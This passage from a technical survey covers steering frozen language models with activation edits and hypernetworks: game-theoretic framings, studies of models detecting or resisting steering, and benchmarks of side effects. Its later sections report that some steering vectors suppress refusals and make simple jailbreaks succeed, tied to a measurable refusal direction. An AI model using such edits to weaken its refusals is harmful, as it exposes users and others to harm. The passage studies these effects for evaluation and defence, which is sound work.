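If both sides choose at the same time, edit 1 is better for the controller whatever the model does, because the controller gets 2 rather than 1 if the model picks A, and 4 rather than 3 if it picks B. The model's best response to edit 1 is A, so the controller gets 2. If the controller instead commits to edit 2 and the model sees this, the model's best response is B, and the controller gets 3. Committing to edit 2 helps the controller, even though edit 1 is better against either choice, because it makes the model switch from A to B.

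A leader can sometimes do even better by committing to a random choice. If the controller commits to making edit 1 with probability two thirds, the model averages 0.67 with either response. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), which applies Stackelberg games to two cars, uses the rule that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under this rule, the model picks B and the controller averages 3.67. If the controller makes edit 1 even slightly more often, the model's best response switches to A and the controller's average drops to about 1.67.

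In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm found an efficient way to compute the best commitment, but it requires knowing the payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that sudden drops like this one make the best commitment much harder to learn through repeated play.

Committing to a random mix of edits doesn't help the controller in steering, because the layers after the edit receive the edit itself, not the probabilities behind it. The edit also always comes before the response. If steering is a game at all, it is therefore a Stackelberg game in which the controller moves first and commits to a single edit.

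### Fixed responses make it an optimisation problem

A frozen model's weights determine how likely each response is for a given prompt and edit, so the model doesn't compare payoffs. Suppose it answers edit 1 with A and edit 2 with B. The controller then only has to compare its own payoffs, 2 for edit 1 and 3 for edit 2, and pick edit 2. Setting all the model's payoffs to zero wouldn't change this choice.

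Random responses don't change this. If the model answers edit 1 with B 30% of the time, edit 1 is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 on average. If it answers edit 2 with B 90% of the time, edit 2 is worth 2.8. In general, the controller looks for the edit *u* that maximises

Σᵣ P(*r* | *u*) · *f*(*u*, *r*)

where *r* is a response, P(*r* | *u*) is its probability under the edit, and *f* is the controller's payoff. This is an ordinary optimisation problem. The response models described earlier are estimates of P or of this whole sum.

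Assigning payoffs to the model can even lead to wrong predictions. If the weights made the model answer A to both edits, a controller that used the payoff table would commit to edit 2 and get a payoff of 1 instead of the predicted 3.

*Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) makes the same reduction for language models in general. It describes a conversation as a game in which a user and a model take turns writing tokens. If one player's behaviour is fixed, the other faces a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an environment responds to each action with fixed probabilities. The paper mostly considers training the model with the user fixed, whereas steering trains the controller with the model fixed.

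Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other players as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen, but incorrect when all players are learning at the same time.

### The case for a cooperative game

The best argument for treating a frozen model as a player is that steering it looks like cooperating with a partner who already knows a language. Developers trained the model on human text and usually then trained it to follow instructions. We can therefore give the controller and the model the same payoff, for example 1 if the answer follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

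The remaining problem is coordination. Suppose adding a vector *v* could mean "write formally" and adding −*v* could mean "write casually", or the other way round. Either convention gives the controller and the model a payoff of 1 each, as long as both use the same one. Training has already fixed the frozen model's convention, so the controller has to learn it.

This description fits some of the results for HyperSteer. Its controller scored higher when it started as a copy of the frozen model, which presumably gave it some of the model's conventions. It also handled instructions that were not in its training data, which would be hard if the meanings of directions were unrelated.

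### Two frozen models that agree on a code

One experiment shows what learning a convention involves. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), two frozen models from different companies play a *referential game*. The sender sees an object and writes a short message. The receiver sees the message and a list of candidate objects, and has to pick the one the sender saw. Both models get a reward of 1 if the receiver picks correctly and 0 otherwise, so this is a common-payoff game.

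In the easier version, an object is a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, which allows 4,096 objects. A message is a string of twelve symbols from an alphabet of two, which also allows 4,096 messages. The two alphabets share no symbols, so the sender can't copy the object into the message. In one code that emerged, each letter had its own block of three symbols, so "zjvx" became "ggm mgm gmm mmm".

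The eight letters can be matched with the eight possible blocks in 40,320 ways, and all work equally well if both models use the same one. A correct guess helps the receiver a lot because it can reveal the blocks for up to four letters at once.

Each model has its own optimiser, which reads the model's scored rounds and rewrites its prompt. The prompt also lists the last 19 rounds. Neither model's weights change. The optimised prompts contained a shared code that worked for objects the models had never played with. The code still worked when the researchers removed the list of recent rounds, so the optimisers had written it into the prompts, where people can read it.

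In the harder version, each object has three letters from an alphabet of six, and each message has eight binary symbols. Encoding each letter separately would take three symbols per letter, or nine in total, which is one too many. A code can instead combine the letters into one number by treating them as digits in base six. For example, the digits 2, 4 and 1 make 2 × 36 + 4 × 6 + 1 = 97, which is 01100001 in binary and fits into eight symbols.

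The models performed near chance on this version until Anand and colleagues made three changes. They penalised the sender for using one message for several objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's prompt, and optimised the sender before the receiver. Even then, only some runs succeeded. Optimising the sender first brings the game closer to steering, since the receiver can learn from a sender whose code is already stable, but the experiment doesn't isolate how much this change helped.

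These models have frozen weights, but each model's prompt changes in response to what the other did, so both adapt and their interaction is a real game. When a controller steers a frozen model, nobody rewrites the model's prompt in reply, so the way it responds stays fixed. The controller still has to learn a convention, as the cooperative reading suggests, but it can do so by optimising against those fixed responses.

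### Persuading a larger model

*Bayesian persuasion* is a Stackelberg game from economics in which the leader influences the follower through information alone. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, used it to let a small model, the advisor, improve the answers of a larger fixed model, the receiver. The protocol has five steps:

1. Each question comes with a set of hints. The advisor and the receiver start with the same prior probabilities μ(*c*) for the hints *c*.
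2. The advisor commits to a signalling strategy π(*g* | *c*), the probability of sending signal *g* when the hint is *c*, and announces it to the receiver.
3. The advisor sees a hint drawn from the prior and sends a signal.
4. The receiver updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of each hint proportional to μ(*c*) · π(*g* | *c*).
5. The receiver gives the answer with the highest expected payoff under its new beliefs.

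For example, suppose two hints are equally likely, and the advisor sends a particular signal 90% of the time for the first and 30% of the time for the second. After this signal, the probability of the first hint is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven hints for each question, each about a different aspect of the solution. The advisor was either GPT-2 (124 million parameters) or Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Each task had 11 receivers. The table gives their average accuracy in percent on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, and on HumanEval, a programming test.

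| Hints given to the receiver | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.3 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| All seven | 40.8 | 11.6 | 29.2 |
| One, drawn from the prior | 43.5 | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| One, chosen with GPT-2 as advisor | 47.6 | 11.2 | 32.5 |
| One, chosen with Phi-2 as advisor | 53.2 | 12.7 | 35.6 |

The receivers date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. According to the abstract, GPT-2 improved mathematical reasoning by 16.1%, which is an average of relative gains over a hint drawn from the prior. In percentage points, the gains were 4.1 on GSM8K and 2.1 on MATH. On HumanEval, the receivers did worse with a hint from the prior than with no hint, so about half of GPT-2's gain there only made up for that loss.

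The more lasting result is that one advisor helped many different receivers. A text hint works on any model that can read it, whereas an activation edit depends on the directions inside one model.

Treating the setup as a game adds little here. Bai and colleagues define the receiver's payoff for an answer as the probability the receiver assigns to it. By definition, its best response is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so the payoff predicts nothing that running the model wouldn't show. In their tests, they also draw a single hint from the updated probabilities and put it into the receiver's prompt. In practice, the advisor is a model trained to select hints for a fixed model, and training it is another optimisation problem.

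### Hypernetworks that predict a best response

Some hypernetworks do have a follower that learns. MacKay and colleagues built one for choosing hyperparameters, which are training settings such as weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). The leader sets a hyperparameter λ to minimise validation error. The follower is the network being trained, which adjusts its weights *w* to minimise its training loss, given λ. Its best response is a function *w*\*(λ).

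Suppose the network has one weight and its training loss is (*w* − 3)² + λ*w*². Its best response is *w*\* = 3/(1 + λ). If the validation loss is (*w* − 2)², the leader should pick λ = 0.5, which makes the weight 2. But λ doesn't appear in the validation loss, so an optimiser that looks only at the direct effect of λ would never change it. MacKay and colleagues write the full gradient as the sum of two terms:

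dF/dλ = ∂F/∂λ + (∂F/∂*w*) · (d*w*\*/dλ)

Here F is the validation loss. The first term is the direct gradient and the second is the response gradient, which measures how the follower's optimum moves when the leader's choice changes. At λ = 0, the direct gradient is 0 and the response gradient is 2 × (−3) = −6, so raising λ lowers the validation loss.

For a real network, finding *w*\*(λ) takes a full training run for each λ. A *best-response hypernetwork* instead learns the function, taking λ as input and outputting weights. In a Self-Tuning Network, each weight matrix is the sum of an ordinary matrix and a second one whose rows scale in proportion to λ. Training alternates between two updates. The first trains the hypernetwork to output good weights for λ with random noise added, and the second uses the hypernetwork's prediction to improve λ.

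The noise has to be the right size. In the example, the best linear approximation near λ = 0 is 3 − 3λ. At λ = 0.1 it gives 2.70, close to the true 2.73, but at λ = 0.5 it gives 1.5 when the true value is 2. If the noise is too large, the hypernetwork can't fit the whole range, and if it is too small, the hypernetwork learns the right weights for the current λ but not how they change with λ.

Bae and Grosse (2020), in *Δ-STN*, observed that the leader needs only the rate at which the weights change with the hyperparameters λ. Their hypernetwork outputs *w*₀ + Θ(λ − λ₀), where λ₀ is the current setting, *w*₀ contains the current weights, and Θ is the Jacobian of the best response, which is −3 in the example. They train *w*₀ as ordinary network weights and use the noise only to learn Θ. This also fixed a fault in the earlier design, which could needlessly push hyperparameters away from zero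 early in training. Both papers report better results than competing methods on image and language tasks.

These hypernetworks predict the follower's response, whereas HyperSteer's hypernetwork produces the leader's move. Developers steering a frozen model don't need such a predictor to replace training runs, because they can run the model to see how it responds to an edit and backpropagate through it to calculate how that response changes as the edit changes.

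### Retraining and joint training

The response gradient becomes relevant to steering if someone retrains the model with the edit in place. Suppose a model outputs *w* + *u*, where *w* is its weight, initially 4, and *u* is the edit. The controller's target output is 6, so it sets *u* to 2. If developers then continue the model's original training with the edit switched on, and the target output in that training is 4, the weight falls to 2 and cancels the edit. The model's best response is *w*\* = 4 − *u*, so every increase in *u* causes an equal decrease in *w*, and no edit has a lasting effect on the output.

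Taking this into account when optimising the controller would show that a larger edit is useless, which optimising against the old weights would never reveal. It makes sense here to call the model, or the developers who train it, a player.

Most retraining isn't a reaction to the controller. If a company releases a new version of a model for unrelated reasons, the model's responses change, and the developers then have a new fixed system to measure.

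Joint training changes both the controller and the model. In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one language model, the planner, to write a plan for solving a problem and another, the reasoner, to carry it out. Each has its own reward function, but both functions include a reward for a correct final answer. The planner's objective assumes that the reasoner has already found its best response to the planner, as in a Stackelberg game.

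Training alternates between the two models, freezing one while the other updates. Each phase is an ordinary optimisation problem, and the models adapt to each other only over several phases. On mathematics and on judging answers, ReMA did better on average than a single model trained with reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues also saw the two models swap roles under some reward settings, which wouldn't be a concern with a frozen model.

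Training two networks together doesn't always require game theory. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) jointly trains a hypernetwork that generates adapters and a base model that predicts how an environment will behave. When both minimise the same loss and one optimiser updates them, they amount to a single larger network. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar distinction for common-payoff games. A central planner can treat the two players' actions as one joint action, but players who learn independently may settle on mismatched conventions.

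A trained follower can also stop being a player once its training ends. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), the leader sets a quality target and a subsidy for costs, and the follower decides how many resources to use. In deployment, the follower is a trained model that returns an action for each signal, so the leader could again optimise against it directly. Similarly, the supervisor in vSFT changes its feedback after each failure while the agent's weights stay the same.

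No published work seems to treat a frozen language model and the generator of its activation edits or adapters as players in a game. These generators are trained with ordinary losses. *HypeLoRA* (2026), for instance, trains its adapter generator with standard cross-entropy and keeps the language model frozen. The game framing comes from research where one player sends the other a message in text, or where both are trained together.

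### Models that notice or correct an edit

A frozen model might still react to an edit while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model started to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation, although the steering was still active.

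Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did both in less than 1% of theirs. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Most research on generated interventions uses models no larger than these four, so this behaviour would rarely appear in it.

The model doesn't need to detect the edit to restart its answer, even though a restart looks like a countermove. McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of steered answers that had contained a restart and had the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The off-topic text alone was enough to trigger a restart, and the edit made restarts less frequent.

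The steered model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. Its text scored 8.7 for relevance when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when it continued after its own correction. The text of the correction may simply be a stronger reminder of the question than an ordinary passage. McKenzie and colleagues also consider it possible that some internal mechanism counteracts the edit.

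Restarts were most common at a steering strength slightly below the one that usually derails an answer. At higher strengths, the text became repetitive. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the share of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. This matters for safety because the model cannot distinguish harmful steering from steering meant to protect users.

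Researchers have also asked models directly whether someone has edited their activations. Lindsey introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a concept vector to the model's activations and asking whether it detects an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. At high strengths, the models talked about the concept instead of reporting the injection.

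Researchers disagree about what these reports mean. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds no evidence that the reports track interventions on a model's hidden states. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald propose that the steered model produces these reports because it finds its input text unusual and infers that something is wrong.

Training makes detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, the best one detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, with no false alarms on unedited inputs. However, the trained models mostly missed vectors that pointed in directions unlike those used in training, even when the vectors were equally long.

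Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five were easier to mislead after being trained to detect steering. If a model were a player that preferred correct answers, detecting an edit should have helped it resist. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rate of steering rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training also damaged Gemma's general abilities, so this is weak evidence about what a well-trained detector could do.

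So far, then, a model that notices or corrects an edit is better described as a system with more complicated responses than as an opponent. Its later responses depend on the text it has already written, but the weights still fix the probabilities at every step. A controller can therefore treat the interaction as a Markov decision process, without assigning payoffs to the model.

To learn when a model will undo its edits, a controller would have to train on whole answers that the model wrote while steered. HyperSteer learns from fixed target answers, so its controller never trains on text in which the model drifts off and recovers. RE-Control learns from text the model wrote itself, but only from unsteered answers, in which McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts.

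## Measuring the intended effect and the side effects

Tests of steering have to cover *side effects*, which are unrequested changes in behaviour, as well as the intended effect. A steered answer can show the wanted behaviour and still be useless because it ignores the user's question. An edit can also make the model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime, even when its ordinary answers look fine.

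### How AxBench scores an answer

The scores for HyperSteer and FLAS in earlier sections follow a procedure that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in *AxBench* (2025). The steered model answers ordinary requests, such as how to look after a wooden table. GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- the concept score C, for how clearly the answer shows the wanted concept
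- the instruct score I, for how closely the answer relates to the user's request
- the fluency score F

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more often.

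| Answer | C | I | F | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good in every respect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear concept, awkward wording | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mediocre in every respect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal answer without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| On both topics but unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show why the three ratings also need to be published separately. An overall score of 0 could mean that the edit did nothing or that it ruined the text. A method that averages 1.0 could likewise produce mediocre answers every time, or perfect answers half the time and failures the other half.

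Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each model. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tried 14 strengths on five requests per concept, then tested the best strength on five other requests. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615, the trained vectors of ReFT-r1 0.543, and differences between mean activations 0.239.

### Held-in and held-out tests

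A test on held-in instructions, those from the training set, measures how well one network can store many interventions. A test on held-out instructions measures whether it can interpret new ones, but a held-out instruction can still be very similar to a training instruction. AxBench's list of about 16,000 concepts includes "numbers and their related formatting in data representation" and "numerical references or identifiers", both of which Jin and colleagues use as examples. A random split could easily put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Holding out whole groups of similar instructions would make the test harder and more informative.

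### Weaknesses of the judge and the concepts

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Wu and colleagues checked the judge by having five people each rate 30 steered answers. The people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57 and with the judge's at 0.58. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, but this agreement isn't very strong, since a correlation of 0.58 means that two sets of ratings share about a third of their variance.

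Averaging over thousands of answers removes random disagreements but leaves any consistent bias in place. One such bias comes from the judge's directions, under which the instruct score depends only on whether the topics match. An answer full of errors can therefore get a 2, as FLAS's answer with an invented statistic about city lights did.

GPT-4o-mini judges the results on AxBench and also wrote the benchmark's training answers. Methods trained on those answers learn to imitate its style, so prompted Gemma models, which write in their own style, may be at a disadvantage. A second judge from a different developer would help show whether this affects the scores.

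Wu and colleagues took the concepts from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which a language model had given a short label. They warn that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Many of the instructions therefore amount to bringing up a given topic, so a good score is weak evidence that a controller can make a model more cautious or stop it giving medical advice.

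Bad labels can also change the ranking of methods. Steering with the autoencoders' features averaged only 0.165 on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and got scores close to LoRA's. Much of the original gap with LoRA seems to have come from steering with features that didn't represent the requested concepts.

### SteerScope's fifteen measures

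AxBench's only checks for side effects are relevance and fluency. SteerScope, the evaluation suite from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, adds nine more:

| Area | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Quality of the answer | Fluency, relevance to the request |
| Knowledge and language understanding | MMLU, SuperGLUE |
| Mathematics | The easiest problems in MATH |
| Following format instructions | IFEval |
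| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA |
| Social bias | Two scores from BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes |
| Refusals | Share of harmful requests answered, share of harmless requests refused |

The other four of its 15 measures are the concept score, transfer to other languages, and two measures of dependence on training data.

The researchers tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including HyperSteer, FLAS, LoRA and two kinds of prompting. For each of eleven side effects, they subtracted the steered model's score from the unsteered model's and divided by the range of the scale, reversing the sign where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the average of these results. For example, if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale and MMLU accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, the losses are 0.20 and 0.05. If the other nine scores don't change, the composite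 is 0.25/11, or about 0.02.

The main result is that no activation steering method achieved more of the intended effect than prompting without a larger composite side effect. Suppose prompting had an intended effect of 1.0 and a composite side effect of 0.03. A method with 1.3 and 0.12 would be stronger but more harmful, and one with 0.8 and 0.02 would be less harmful but weaker. Someone who needs a very strong effect may still prefer a steering method despite its larger side effects.

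The strongest example is A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's gated vectors that edits every layer. It raised the concept score by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

A composite depends on how much weight each measure gets, so the researchers drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often some other method beat prompting on both counts. When all sets of weights were equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it happened in 11% of draws on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. Activation steering can therefore be the better choice for someone who cares about only one or two kinds of side effect.

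Losses and gains can also cancel out in the composite. If steering lowered the rate of answering harmful requests by 30 points and raised the rate of refusing harmless ones by 30 points, the changes would add up to zero. A large change in one measure can also look small, since a 55-point rise in the rate of answering harmful requests, with everything else unchanged, would give a composite of only 0.05.

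### How FLAS can win one comparison and lose another

Jin and colleagues reported that FLAS beats prompting on AxBench. A method can score higher on AxBench and still have more side effects, which explains part of the apparent conflict with SteerScope. AxBench's score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores. If relevance and fluency are both 2, raising the concept score from 1 to 2 lifts the mean from 1.5 to 2, even if the model can no longer do arithmetic.

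The table gives the results for A-PSR as changes from the unsteered model, for English prompts and 50 text concepts. The first four columns of numbers are for the 2B model. "Written prompt" means that a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a prompt for each concept, and "fixed prompt" means one standard sentence with the concept filled in.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain, 2B | Overall gain, 9B |
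| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 | 1.028 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.601 | 0.985 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 | 1.180 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 0.584 | 0.913 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 | 0.615 | 0.854 |

A-PSR beat the written prompt on AxBench's overall score on both models. On the 2B model, its composite side effect was 0.11, of which losses in relevance and fluency account for only about 0.025. The other nine measures must therefore have fallen by an average of roughly ten points, and an AxBench score would not include those losses.

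The choice of measures doesn't explain why FLAS lost to the written prompt in SteerScope, because it also lost on AxBench's own score. It scored 0.615 on the 2B model, far below the 1.015 that Jin and colleagues reported, while prompting did slightly better than in their comparison.

The most likely reason is that SteerScope trained FLAS on 500 concepts instead of about 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, 500 concepts were too few to beat prompting. This may not be the whole explanation, because those experiments used held-out concepts, while SteerScope tested every method on concepts from its training set, which should be easier.

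Other differences may have contributed. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote SteerScope's training answers, so FLAS no longer learned to imitate the judge. The same model also wrote the prompts for the prompting baseline, which GPT-4o-mini had written in AxBench. HyperSteer's controller had four layers, compared with 22 or 34 in its best published version. SteerScope is therefore good evidence about hypernetworks trained on a few hundred instructions, but it doesn't show how the full-sized versions would compare.

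The comparison also depends on which prompt is the baseline. Jin and colleagues point out that prompting involves easily overlooked work, since a more capable model has to write a prompt for each concept. On the 2B model, FLAS did about as well as the fixed prompt, which avoids this work. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt beat both hypernetworks.

### Prompts in other languages

SteerScope also tested the same 50 concepts with matching prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The last column of the table shows how much of each method's overall gain in English remained, on average, in the other four languages. The arrows run from the English value to the average for the other four. All figures are for the 2B model.

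| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Share of gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written prompt | 0.957 → 1.029 | 0.111 → 0.197 | 0.014 → 0.016 | 1.00 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 → 0.800 | 0.343 → 0.721 | 0.156 → 0.446 | 0.57 |
| FLAS | 1.061 → 0.465 | 0.671 → 0.572 | 0.146 → 0.281 | 0.43 |

Prompting kept its whole gain because the concept came through slightly more strongly, which offset a slight drop in the relevance of its answers. HyperSteer brought up the concept as often in other languages as in English, but its answers strayed further from the user's request and became much less fluent. Someone who checked only whether the concept appeared would wrongly conclude that HyperSteer worked equally well in every language.

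FLAS failed in a different way: its concept score rose less than half as much as in English and fluency also fell, while relevance improved a little. This may be because FLAS computes its edits from the activation at each token, and activations for other languages may differ from those it was trained on. But HyperSteer also uses activations from the prompt, and it kept its effect on the concept.

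Both hypernetworks did better on the 9B model, where HyperSteer kept 0.76 of its gain and FLAS kept 0.70, compared with 0.95 for the written prompt. FLAS's effect on the concept now fell only a little, from 1.150 to 1.011. Its main problem, like HyperSteer's, was the loss in relevance, which rose from 0.412 to 0.708.

### How much training data each method needs

In SteerScope's full training set, each concept has 144 examples, half of which show the concept. The researchers also trained on 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and compared the overall gains with those from the full set. HyperSteer kept a large share of its gain with a few examples, while FLAS, LoRA and A-PSR needed more.

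In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, HyperSteer gained 0.714 on the 9B model and FLAS gained 0.171. On the 2B model, they gained 0.251 and 0.053. The written prompt, which needs no training examples, gained 1.062 on the 9B model and 0.785 on the 2B model.

The researchers repeated this test with five different samples of 24 examples. On the 2B model, the standard deviation of HyperSteer's gain for a typical concept was 0.092. For FLAS it was only 0.049, but that was nearly as large as its average gain. A small standard deviation can mean that a method is reliable or that it has little effect, so interpreting it requires looking at the gain too.

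Developers with little data for each instruction would therefore probably do better with HyperSteer than with FLAS, and those with only a few hundred instructions should try prompting first.

### Reasoning, bias, truthfulness and refusals

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* plots the effects on mathematics, bias, truthfulness and refusals over a range of strengths but doesn't tabulate them, so the exact figures for HyperSteer and FLAS cover only relevance and fluency. On the 9B model, methods that did badly on one side effect tended to do badly on others, but refusals of harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most of them. Measuring one side effect is therefore not enough to judge the rest.

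On the 2B model, weak positive steering raised MMLU accuracy for some methods, while steering in the opposite direction gave no improvement or lowered accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that the added concept interacts with the skill being tested, since random disturbance should have a similar effect in both directions.

Two other studies looked more closely at safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or stop refusing harmful requests. They then measured changes in other areas, including political views, moral judgement and flattery of the user. They call these unintended changes *entanglement* and measure them with

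E = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 0.3 and another falls by 0.3, the average change is 0 but E is 0.3.

All five steering methods changed behaviour outside their target. Social behaviours such as flattery were the most affected. Suppressing refusals often made moral judgements worse. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in some models and to the right in others, so the direction of a side effect in one model does not reliably predict its direction in another.

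Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits with no obvious link to refusals. They measured how often the models answered harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Some vectors made the models much easier to jailbreak, and others made them harder to jailbreak. The effect was hard to predict from the name of the trait. For instance, steering towards coordination with other AIs made jailbreaks less likely to succeed.

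The steering vector's direction was a better predictor of its effect on jailbreaks. Li and colleagues estimated a refusal direction *r*, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. On five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and *r* explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected jailbreaks, but the relationship didn't hold on the smallest model.

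A developer can remove the part of a vector *v* that lies along the refusal direction *r*. With *r* scaled to length 1, the new vector is *v* − (*v*·*r*)*r*. For example, if *v* is (3, −4) and *r* is (0, 1), the cosine similarity is −0.8, so *v* pushes strongly against refusal. Subtracting −4*r* leaves (3, 0). Li and colleagues found that this correction reduced the effect on jailbreaks. However, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part but isn't confined to any single known direction.

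Neither Siu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a hypernetwork. The vectors a hypernetwork generates are added to the same activations as fixed vectors, so they could have the same side effects. They are also harder to audit than a fixed vector, which developers can test once, because HyperSteer produces a new vector for each combination of instruction and prompt. A developer could compute *v*·*r* for each new vector and reject those that oppose refusal too strongly, but someone would first have to check whether this measure predicts jailbreaks for generated vectors.

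### Changed conditions at a fixed strength

A method that works on clean test prompts may fail when users write differently. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose one strength for each method on calibration data and keep it for every later test. A method then has to pass three checks:

1. It produces the wanted behaviour on ordinary prompts.
2. It doesn't lower scores on general tests such as MMLU too much.
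3. It keeps its effect when the prompts change, for example through role-play introductions, different templates, translation or Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

Keeping the strength fixed makes the test realistic, since nobody retunes a deployed system for each user. Choosing the best strength for each condition would also make a method look more robust than it is.

Ding and colleagues tested four kinds of steering vector on six models, using multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours. Some methods failed on ordinary prompts. On questions about hallucination, Llama-2-7B-chat chose the target answer 58% of the time without steering. A vector built from the difference between mean activations raised this to 84%, but a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, lowered it to 28%. On the 13B version, the difference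 vector did not change how often the model chose the target answer.

Changing the prompt weakened some of the successful vectors. On the 7B model, the difference vector raised the benchmark's main control score from 0.59 to 0.78, but the score fell to 0.67 with a role-play introduction and to 0.72 with a changed template. On Gemma-7B, the role-play introduction lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.75, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the prompt.

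FaithSteer-BENCH doesn't include a hypernetwork either. Its results also come from multiple-choice questions, which don't test fluency or relevance. A controller for free text needs to be tested with the same prompt changes, but scored on AxBench's three ratings instead of its choice of answer.

### A minimum test plan

A developer who has trained a controller for one frozen model could test it as follows:

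1. **Choose the instructions.** Hold out whole groups of similar instructions, and include the kinds that users will give, such as requests about tone, format and caution. Use at least 100 held-out instructions with ten prompts each. Jin and colleagues' figures for FLAS imply a standard error of about 0.024 for this design. Spending the same 1,000 answers on 20 instructions with 50 prompts each would roughly double it.
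2. **Choose the baselines.** Run the unsteered model, a fixed prompt, and a prompt that a stronger model has written for each instruction. If the instructions are known in advance, add separately trained vectors or adapters. The wrong-instruction controls in the next section belong in the same run.
3. **Fix the strength.** Choose it on validation data and leave it alone for all later tests. Also record results at several lower and higher strengths, so that the controller and prompting can be compared at the same level of intended effect.
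4. **Score the answers.** Report the concept, relevance and fluency ratings separately, along with the harmonic mean and the share of answers that scored 0. Have people rate a sample, check factual claims in it, and repeat the automatic ratings with a judge from another developer.
5. **Measure side effects.** Test knowledge, mathematics, format-following, truthfulness and bias under many different instructions. Test refusals in both directions, with harmful and harmless requests. Publish every change and the worst instruction for each measure, because an average can hide both.
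6. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the ratings in at least two other languages, with a role-play introduction, and late in a long conversation. Repeat the refusal tests with simple jailbreaks.
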